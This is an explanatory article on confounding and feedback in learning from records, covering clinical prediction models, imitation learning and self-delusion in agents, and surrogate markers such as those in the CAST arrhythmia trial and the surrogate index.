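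Retraining never converges here because of the threshold. A tiny change in the prediction, from just below 40% to just above it, changes the outcome for 30 patients in 100. No finite ε can bound such a jump, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Many care protocols use thresholds, so this problem can arise in practice.

Retraining can also make a harmful prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital using a model to decide who may receive heart and lung support from an ECMO machine. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Without ECMO, these patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. That prediction is stable, because further retraining will confirm it. If ECMO improves, the records will not show that it could now save such patients,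 because none of them receive it.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations, to help interpret a fall in accuracy. If staff usually follow them, the fall may be a sign of success. But the model may also have exaggerated the risk from the start, which high compliance does not rule out. Hospitals could find out by treating some patients without using the model and retraining it on their outcomes, an approach that Fybish and Susnjak discuss. This is ethically difficult because some of those patients would miss a treatment that the model would have recommended.

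### Learning from one's own choices

People can also mislead themselves with records of their own past decisions, even when no prediction model is involved. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2025) uses a theoretical model to work out how much worse off this can leave them. People in the model compare average outcomes with and without an action, sometimes holding other recorded variables fixed, and take the difference as the action's effect. In the basic version, the action has no effect, so anyone who takes it against their own preference ends up worse off.

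In his main example, parents want to know whether chess improves their children's maths. Suppose that 20 of every 100 children like chess, and the same 20 are good at maths. Being good at maths is worth 1, and a reluctant child who is made to play loses 0.5. At first, only the children who like chess play, so every player is good at maths and no one else is. Parents conclude that chess is worth 1 and make all their children play. With 80 reluctant players, the average loss across all 100 children is 0.4.

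But the new players are not good at maths, so the correlation weakens and some parents stop insisting. The system reaches a steady state when the apparent benefit of chess equals its cost. This happens when 20 of the 80 reluctant children play. Half of the 40 players are then good at maths and none of the other children are, so the apparent benefit is 0.5. The average loss has fallen to 0.1.

More generally, let s be the share of children who like chess and k the cost of making a reluctant child play. If k is greater than s, the steady-state loss is s(1 − k). For any k, the loss is at most s(1 − s), which is never more than a quarter of the value of being good at maths. The loss is limited because acting on the false belief produces data that weaken it. Parents still bear the larger loss until they reach the steady state, and Spiegler leaves open whether people generally do.

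The loss also depends on which variables people control for. It is zero if everyone has the same preference and people differ only in their lists of control variables, with each list containing all of the next shorter one. People with the longest list control for everything that anyone else reacts to, so they correctly see no effect and never take the action. Their behaviour therefore cannot confound the records for people with the next longest list, who also correctly see no effect, and the same reasoning applies to each shorter list.

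This protection disappears when people control for different variables. In Spiegler's example, firms' profits depend on a financial and a technical factor. Half of the firms consult a financial analyst and half a technical one, and each analyst controls only for their own factor. Suppose there are 400 firms, all combinations of good and bad factors are equally common, and only firms with both factors good make a profit. Each firm takes a costly and useless action whenever its analyst's factor is good.

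Of the 200 firms with good finances, 150 take the action, and 100 of those make a profit. None of the other 50 makes a profit. The financial analyst concludes that the action raises the chance of profit from zero to two thirds, although it has no effect, and the technical analyst makes the same mistake. If the action costs less than two thirds of the profit, both kinds of firm will keep taking it. In other versions of this situation, the loss can come close to the largest possible in the model.

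Adding a control can therefore make everyone worse off. If the technical analysts controlled for nothing, the lists would be nested again, and neither group would take the action in a steady state. Doctors who respond to different signs and then learn from their pooled records could face the same problem as the analysts. However, these results come from a simple model with two possible actions, and Spiegler does not test them on real decisions.

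### How much researchers have measured

There is much more theory about these loops than evidence from deployed systems. To measure D(θ) directly, researchers would have to deploy many models and wait for people to respond to each one. A bank might wait years to learn how one lending model affects defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected this kind of data. Most experiments instead take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react, often one in which people change their features to get a better score.

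Evidence is easier to collect when predictions affect outcomes but not the input features. In some US school districts, for example, a prediction that a student may not graduate leads to extra help, but it cannot change the student's past grades. Kehrenberg and colleagues point to two studies with real data of this kind, one of them on Wisconsin public schools. Neither study focused mainly on performative prediction, and neither dataset is public.

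Fybish and Susnjak also found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed algorithms only in theory or on synthetic data. They cite medical evidence that self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affect survival, but the radiotherapy, sepsis and ECMO cases only illustrate what could happen and do not show how often hospitals cause such harm.

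## Do agents trained on recorded behaviour make the same mistake?

In the cases so far, people acted on a model's predictions. A model can also act on its own by predicting what a skilled person would do next and then doing it, which is called *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, developers train a model on recordings of what a demonstrator saw and did, so that it learns to predict the action from the observations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats many recent agent models, including robot controllers built on vision-language models, as extensions of this method.

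An agent trained on recorded behaviour learns the policy of the operator, here the demonstrator, instead of the effect of the controlled input. It can copy a good driver without anyone knowing what braking does. But the copy can still fail if the recordings don't show why the demonstrator acted, as is usually the case, or if they leave out something the demonstrator knew.

Other agents learn from logs of past decisions and their results, an approach called *offline reinforcement learning*. These agents can make the same mistake as the shop owner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an algorithm may learn that higher prices always bring more sales.

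### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only once the car is braking, this network doesn't start braking when a pedestrian steps into the road.

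The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking well because drivers rarely change action from one instant to the next. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver starts or stops braking once every ten seconds on average. A rule that uses the light to repeat the previous action is then right in 99 frames out of 100. The rule is still useless for driving, because a car that follows it and sets off without braking will never brake. All of its errors fall in the frames that matter, where the driver starts or stops braking.

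When something such as a pedestrian makes the driver brake, braking turns on the light. The cause is usually still there a moment later, so the driver keeps braking. De Haan and colleagues therefore treat the previous situation and action as a confounder of the light and the current action. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

The researchers tested for this problem in five simulated tasks, which were MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two sets of imitators, one of which received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. Both sets had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but the imitators with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the imitators with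 the extra input predicted the held-out actions better but scored lower when they played.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Dequan Wang and others, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| Input | Held-out error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
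| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrator better but drove about half as far. De Haan and colleagues call these results "strong evidence", which is a little generous because the spreads around the numbers of interventions and collisions overlap. Still, the pattern matches the shop example, where the rule that scored best on held-out weeks had the wrong sign for the effect of price.

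### Choosing among causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. Each of the n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train one network to cover them all. In each training step, they hide a random subset of the inputs and give the network a list of those that remain. The trained network provides a separate policy for every graph.

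Many of these policies fit the recordings about equally well, so choosing among them requires new information. One way to get it is to pick a graph, run its policy for an episode, and record the total reward. The researchers then regress reward on which inputs were visible. This gives each input a weight, so they don't need to try every graph. The other way is to collect the situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them.

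Running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, while a standard alternative needed about 1,500 on Hopper. On the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, their method then brought the imitators back to the level they reached without the extra input, and in Enduro it improved them. Asking the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for earning reward.

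The method needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant variables. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each mixed all of them, the reward after running policies fell from −137 to −145, and the reward after asking the expert from −140 to −165. They also tested the method only in tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves.

### Feedback as the explanation

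In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that imitators fail in this way but reject the causal explanation. They point out that the supposed confounder is in the data in these experiments. If the recordings contain everything the expert reacts to and cover every combination of inputs, a flexible enough model with unlimited data will recover the expert's policy. They therefore blame limited data or an unsuitable model.

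Shalizi made the same point about the homeowner, and it also fails when two inputs are perfectly correlated, as the brake light and the pedestrian very nearly are. In the invented recording above, the previous action differs from the current one in only one frame in 100, and a model has to learn to tell them apart from those frames.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the damage to *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. Feedback makes the shift worse. If the imitator brakes by mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input, which leads it to keep braking. Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, and a task has T steps. An early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion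 to T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, the upper limit is 10 mistakes. If the same error rate held in the situations the imitator gets into, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.1.

The DAgger method gets close to the smaller figure by letting the imitator act, asking the expert what to do in each situation the imitator reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. Few experts have time for this, but Spencer and colleagues argue that consulting them again is often unnecessary. If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, collecting more recordings is enough. If it cannot, but the expert at least occasionally visited every situation the imitator will reach, developers can run the imitator in a simulator and give more weight to recordings that resemble the situations it reaches. They have to go back to the expert only when the imitator reaches situations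 the expert never visited.

### What the evidence says about the two remedies

The causal account recommends removing inputs such as the brake light. The feedback account recommends keeping them and training the model for the situations it will create. Spencer and colleagues trained plain behavioural clones on 25 demonstrations per task, with and without the previous action as an input, and compared their average rewards:

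| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

Spencer and colleagues found that including the previous action as an input did no harm on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found that it did. This favours the feedback account, because the same input should mislead any imitator if the causal structure alone were to blame. On Walker2d and Ant, rewards did fall when the clone received its previous action as input, but they varied too much between runs to be conclusive. Spencer and colleagues have no comparable demonstration of their own remedy, because plain cloning did so well on these tasks that it left almost nothing to improve. They conclude that the field needs harder tasks.

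Later work on robots suggests that removing inputs can become an endless task. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone controller learned to copy its last velocity command. When its developers withheld that command, the controller copied the measured velocity instead, which is hard to withhold from a drone. The developers used an automatic planner with extra information to label every situation the controller reached, much as DAgger uses an expert. *BPP* (2026) adds that other irrelevant patterns in long histories can also mislead robots. Adding history still often makes robot imitators worse.

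The feedback account is therefore the better guide when the recordings contain everything the expert reacted to. But Spencer and colleagues concede that an unobserved confounder would make the agent perform poorly even with unlimited data.

### Taking one's own guess as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe what can happen when recordings omit something the expert knew. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the recordings don't include how the expert knew.

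As a forecaster, the model is perfect. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens the left box, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right. Now let the model act in the expert's place. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say the left one. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it calculates

P(prize | left) = P(prize is left | left) · 1 + P(prize is right | left) · 0 = 1

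The model is now certain of a prize because of a coin toss. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The choice then carries no information about the location, so both arrangements keep their original probability:

P(prize | do(left)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

This is the most extreme form of the error in the insulin table. The factor P(x | u) / P(x) is now 2 when the prize is on the left and 0 when it is on the right.

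In a longer task, the delusion can grow with each action. Ortega and colleagues use an example with five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. If it plays machine 3, wins nothing, and treats the play as its own intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls to about 8%. But if it treats the play as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the play multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by six and the loss divides them by only three. The odds therefore double each time the imitator plays machine 3 and loses.

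Imitators that treated their own actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. Imitators that treated them as interventions ended on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

The imitator should keep its actions in the record, because it has to remember which machine it played to learn anything from the payout. Ortega and colleagues say that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. The agent also needs to know the causal graph to do the right calculation. For example, if opening a box put the prize there, a probability of 1 would be correct.

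They also concede that the delusion arises only when there are hidden confounders. If the imitator can see where the prize is, both calculations give the same answer. If its observations reveal most of what the expert knew, the error is small. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the possible delusion by how far the expert's informed choices diverge from those the model predicts without the expert's knowledge (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is one bit with the two boxes and about 0.55 bits with the slot machines.

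Ortega and colleagues train an imitator to avoid the delusion by letting it choose its own actions. After each action, the informed expert reveals what they would have done, and the imitator is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The episode then continues from the imitator's action. Because the imitator's past actions carry no hidden information during training, it learns not to infer any from them. The procedure resembles DAgger, but here no amount of data or model capacity would remove the need for it.

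Fixed recordings do not allow this, because a recording becomes unusable once the imitator departs from it. Switching to another recording that begins with the imitator's action does not help, because the expert in it may have been reacting to a different hidden situation. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from such recordings alone an open problem.

### Demonstrators who know more than the imitator

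Developers can create the gap themselves, because they often train a teacher with full information in a simulator and then have a student with ordinary sensors copy it. *RAIL* (2026) notes that no student can match a teacher that uses information the student cannot recover. For example, a teacher that can see every neighbouring cell of a maze never needs to turn and look around, so it never demonstrates this to the student. The paper proposes restricting the teacher, during its own training, to information the student can also obtain.

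Language models have the same problem when a copy of the model that can see a reference answer teaches a copy that cannot. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters that continued from failed attempts at a problem reached a correct answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. The student can at best match the teacher's average behaviour across all the references the teacher might have seen, so it can become less certain without becoming more capable. In the two-box example, it would open each box half the time.

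If the recordings already exist, researchers need assumptions about the confounders. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) use the causal graph to work out which recorded variables the imitator should adjust for. In their confounded test environments, all the methods that ignored causal structure failed to learn meaningful behaviour, while their method sometimes did better than the expert.

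Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden factors that the expert knew from those the expert did not. In their airline example, experts set profit margins based on the season and upcoming events, which the data omit. Operating costs, which the experts did not know at the time, also affect the final price. An imitator should infer the season from past records but ignore the costs. A clone cannot separate the effects of the two. If costs stay high for several weeks, one high price predicts the next, and the clone learns to charge more because the last price was high.

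Their method assumes that the cost disturbance adds to the price and that disturbances at least k steps apart are unrelated. The history up to k steps ago then helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current disturbance, so it can serve as an instrument. If aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ the history so far and π the imitator's policy, the right policy satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

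In words, the part of the action that the policy doesn't explain must average zero for every older history. Ordinary cloning also conditions on the recent history, so it fits the disturbance too. To avoid this, Shao and colleagues first train a model to generate recent histories from older ones, then fit the policy using the generated histories.

They tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Ordinary clones did little better than random, even with access to the full history. A method that accounted for the disturbance but not the expert's private knowledge did better, and the new method did best. Its advantage shrank as k rose from 1 to 20, because older history is less informative about the present, and had almost disappeared on ticket pricing at k = 20.

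The method depends on k, which developers generally cannot verify from the data. Shao and colleagues also warn against using it where disturbances are not additive, as is typical in healthcare. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, propose a test for finding a valid instrument when a confounder affects actions over several steps. These methods solve part of the problem that Ortega and colleagues left open, but only where their assumptions hold.

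### Learned world models

Some agents plan with a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action they might take. Such a model must capture the effect of the action on the outcome. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that a model of outcomes given recorded actions does not automatically predict the results of actions the agent chooses. Predicting those results requires recordings with enough variety in the actions and an argument that rules out confounding.

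A world model can learn to ignore actions if the recorded actions vary too little. *AnyGoal* (2026) considers recordings from a single policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given situation. The model can then predict the next state from the current one alone, by learning what usually happens under that policy. If a planner tests a different action, the model may predict the same next state. FlatASCEND made a different error with insulin. Its predictions did respond to the drug, but in the wrong direction. Both errors make a model unreliable for a planner that has to compare actions.

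### Language-model agents

A language model's context can contain both text written by people and text the model produced. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model that treats the two alike will be misled by its own output. In their invented example, a chatbot tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then says again that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

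Tests on real models show something similar. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. The researchers also read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) fit this pattern. They caution that deciding which steps were correct is subjective. According to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), larger models have the problem too.

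Agents also get stuck in loops, repeating an action and getting the same result. *DeLoop* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, looped at least once in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history and in 57.3% when it worked from summaries. Training the model on examples of its own loops reduced the rate with summaries to 6.1%.

Self-delusion would produce such loops, as with the slot machines, but so would plain copying, which needs no hidden confounder. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a tool call that has just failed, relates this repetition to an earlier finding that the more often a sentence appears in a model's context, the more likely the model is to produce it again. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by choosing a fact that was available to the writers of the training text but not to the model, and checking whether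 the model becomes more confident about that fact after making its own guess.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* points out a further complication in the original tests of self-conditioning, which inserted mistakes into the history but had no environment for those mistakes to affect. In practice, a mistaken command may have deleted a file, and an agent whose history omits the command will plan as if the file were still there.

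*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* argues that a model can first learn the structure of a task from recordings, and that a little further training on the correct distribution of actions can then remove the delusion. Developers now commonly train language-model agents on the results of the agents' own actions, so an analysis of a purely predictive model may overstate the problem in current systems.

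## When does pushing a marker move the outcome?

A shop's manager or a ward's doctors were already setting the input while their records built up, but people at first only measure many markers. Doctors measure something in the blood, or a website counts clicks, and the number turns out to predict an outcome people care about. Later, somebody tries to improve the outcome by improving the number.

Suppose that a marker S and an outcome Y both depend on a patient's underlying health U, and that an action A can also raise the marker:

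S = U + A

Y = 2U

Nobody took the action in the past, so A is 0 throughout the records. The marker S therefore equals U, and a line fitted to the records predicts the outcome Y with a slope of 2 and no error. If a doctor sets A to 1, S rises by one unit and the line predicts that Y will rise by two, but Y does not change. Similarly, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises a marker without the pupils learning anything more.

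The slope misleads because U affects both S and Y. Nobody was setting S, so no operator's policy distorts these records. An action that improved U by one unit would raise S by one and Y by two, as the line predicts. The same rise in S can therefore come with a two-unit rise in Y or no rise at all, depending on what caused it, and records in which A never varied contain no evidence about A's effect.

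### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a marker a *surrogate* when it stands in for the outcome of a trial. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the marker, and a better marker goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013) notes in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that this can happen even when the marker and the outcome are strongly correlated.

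An intervention can improve a marker without improving the outcome if it also causes harm that bypasses the marker. In the invented figures below, 2,000 patients have extra heartbeats, and half of them get a drug that suppresses them.

| Group | Extra beats | Patients | Deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | Stopped | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| No drug | Continued | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Drug | Stopped | 800 | 88 (11%) |
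| Drug | Continued | 200 | 32 (16%) |

Suppose that stopping the extra beats lowers the risk of death by five percentage points. The drug stops them in 600 more patients, which prevents 30 deaths. But it also raises the risk by six points for everyone who takes it, which causes 60 deaths. The total rises from 90 deaths to 120. A researcher who counted only heartbeats and applied the untreated death rates would have predicted 60 deaths.

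In general, if the effects add up, the effect of a treatment on the outcome is

(effect on the marker) × (effect of the marker on the outcome) + direct effect

Here the death rate changes by 0.6 × (−5) + 6 = +3 percentage points. The marker reflects only the first term. Comparing treated patients with each other would not reveal the problem either, because those whose extra beats stopped still die less often than the others (11% against 16%).

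### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Ventricular arrhythmias, abnormal rhythms that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, are associated with more deaths from heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that this association led to the approval of a drug that reduced the arrhythmias. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing extra ventricular beats after a heart attack would save lives.

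Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a goal of 4,400. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to find out who responded, then randomly assigned the responders, double-blind, to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. Every patient in the randomised comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the marker.

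In April 1989, the organisers stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch summarises the final analysis of these two drugs, after an average follow-up of ten months: 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The deaths break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
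| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate, mostly through the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. A shared cause cannot explain this by itself. If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed the death rate, as in the example with S and A. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not reflect. The trial does not show whether suppressing the beats by a safer method would help.

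It also did not establish the effect of the third drug, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators kept comparing moricizine with placebo in a second phase, and changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a marker is a valid surrogate only if the outcome is independent of the treatment among patients with the same marker value. Once a doctor knows a patient's marker value, learning whether the patient took the drug should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The invented heart drug fails this test because, among patients whose extra beats stopped, 11% of those on the drug die, compared with 5% of those not on it.

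*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a marker can transmit the whole effect of a treatment and still fail the criterion. This can happen when the marker and the outcome share causes, because the marker is then a collider, like lung disease in the covid example. In the earlier example, S = U + A and Y = 2U. Among patients whose marker is 5, those who did not get the action have U = 5 and Y = 10, while those who got it have U = 4 and Y = 8. The action therefore predicts a lower outcome among these patients, although it has no effect on the outcome.

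A marker can also pass the test without having any effect on the outcome. Suppose a different drug improves underlying health by one unit, so that S rises by one and Y by two. Y then equals 2S in treated and untreated patients alike, and the criterion holds. A regulator who took this as proof that the marker was valid, and used it to judge a drug that worked like A, would credit that drug with two units of benefit when it had none. So a trial that confirms the criterion for one treatment does not establish it for treatments that move the marker in another way.

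### When the direction can be trusted

Often a decision-maker needs to know only whether a treatment helps or harms. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a marker might mislead:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the marker?
- Might confounding explain the association between the marker and the outcome?
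- Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The invented heart drug is a case of direct harm, and S = U + A is a case of confounding. In an example of the remaining possibility, 60 of 100 patients have an incurable disease. A drug makes their abnormal readings normal, but they die anyway. The other 40 survive only as long as their reading stays normal, and the drug makes it abnormal. The drug therefore raises the number of normal readings from 40 to 60 but reduces the number of survivors from 40 to zero. Statisticians call this a lack of *transitivity* because the drug improves readings on average and a normal reading improves survival on average, but the two effects occur in different people.

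If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the marker deserves more confidence, though this is still a matter of judgement. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates a set of formal conditions from earlier work. Let S₁ and Y₁ be a patient's marker and outcome with treatment, and S₀ and Y₀ the same without it, with higher values better. The paradox cannot occur if:

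1. within each group, patients with a higher marker are at least as likely to have an outcome above any given level;
2. treatment makes a marker above any given level at least as likely;
3. at every value of the marker, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated patients to have an outcome above any given level.

The proof takes two steps:

P(Y₁ > y) = Σ_s P(S₁=s) · P(Y₁ > y | S₁=s)

≥ Σ_s P(S₁=s) · P(Y₀ > y | S₀=s)

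≥ Σ_s P(S₀=s) · P(Y₀ > y | S₀=s) = P(Y₀ > y)

The first inequality replaces the treated patients' chances of a good outcome with the untreated patients' chances, which are no better under condition 3. The second replaces the treated patients' markers with the untreated patients' markers, which are no higher under condition 2. Under condition 1, lower markers are not associated with better outcomes.

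All three invented examples violate condition 3. Checking that condition requires outcomes for both treated and untreated patients, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. The conditions are therefore most useful for deciding whether a marker that worked in one trial can replace the outcome in a later trial of a similar treatment.

Statisticians are still refining such conditions. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews work that derives testable versions of them, measures how well they hold across different studies, and puts an upper bound on the share of individuals for whom a good marker could hide harm. A treatment that helps on average can still harm some of the people whose markers it improves.

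### The surrogate index

One marker rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs an experiment that records the treatment and the early results but ends before the long-term outcome is known. It also needs a separate set of observational records that contains the early results and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment.

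The *surrogate index* is E[Y | S, v], the expected outcome Y given the early results S and what the researchers know about each person beforehand, v. The researchers estimate it from the observational records, calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and compare its average between treated and untreated people. With a linear model, this comparison amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each early result by that result's coefficient and adding the products. For example, smaller classes might raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

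The answer is correct under three assumptions:

- Nothing confounds the treatment in the experiment, which random assignment guarantees.
- The early results and v together satisfy Prentice's criterion (*surrogacy*).
- The long-term outcome depends on the early results and v in the same way in both datasets (*comparability*), and the observational records cover every combination that appears in the experiment.

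Athey and colleagues prove that data divided in this way cannot reveal a violation of the main independence conditions. In their online advertising example, data on informative ads show that people who click are more likely to buy. An index based on clicks would overrate a clickbait ad, which attracts clicks without making anybody want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error. More early results help when they capture more of the ways a treatment works, but they don't necessarily remove shared causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* warns that ignoring these causes makes the index overstate long-term effects, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for the same reason.

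Athey and colleagues tested the index on a nine-year job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes in Riverside and the treatment assignments in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then tried to recover Riverside's long-term result. An index based on the first six quarters came close to the full experiment's estimate of the effect on average employment, with a standard error 35% smaller. The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out variation in the outcome that the early results do not predict. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme.

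*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that predicting an outcome from early results can work much better than using those results as targets. After the first month, such a prediction, called a surrogate index, gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But policies chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo.

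### Checking a marker across many experiments

Another way to validate a marker is to collect many past experiments and check whether treatments that moved the marker more also moved the outcome more. *RISE* calls a marker that passes this kind of test a *trial-level* surrogate. Such a marker predicts a treatment's average effect on the outcome, but not necessarily its effect on an individual.

Random assignment protects each experiment from confounding, but confounding can return when researchers compare estimates across experiments. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments in which the treatment does nothing, and a confounder U determines both the marker (S = U) and the outcome (Y = 2U). By chance, average U will differ slightly between the two groups in each experiment. If the difference is d, the estimated effect is d on the marker and 2d on the outcome. Plotting the 1,000 pairs of estimates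 gives a line with a slope of 2, although no treatment had any effect.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and several remedies. Larger experiments reduce the chance differences. Researchers can also split each experiment at random and measure the effect on the marker in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so the false slope disappears.

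A marker validated on one kind of change may fail on another. Sigerson and colleagues relate a participant's example in which day-7 activity predicted day-60 activity in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everybody a notification every seven days, but this would break the relationship between the two. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large. The remaining long experiments include few changes with effects that large, especially obviously bad ones, so they give little guidance about them.

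### How well early results have predicted later ones

Sigerson and colleagues base their work on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most participants thought that a change that looks good in the short run rarely turns out bad in the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft reported finding no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

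Sigerson and colleagues also collected some reversals:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook weakened quality rules in some users' feeds | Activity higher after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

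All three changes affected quality, which people may take months to notice. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first worked harder to finish the same task, so the worse results would have raised the number of searches. Users then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

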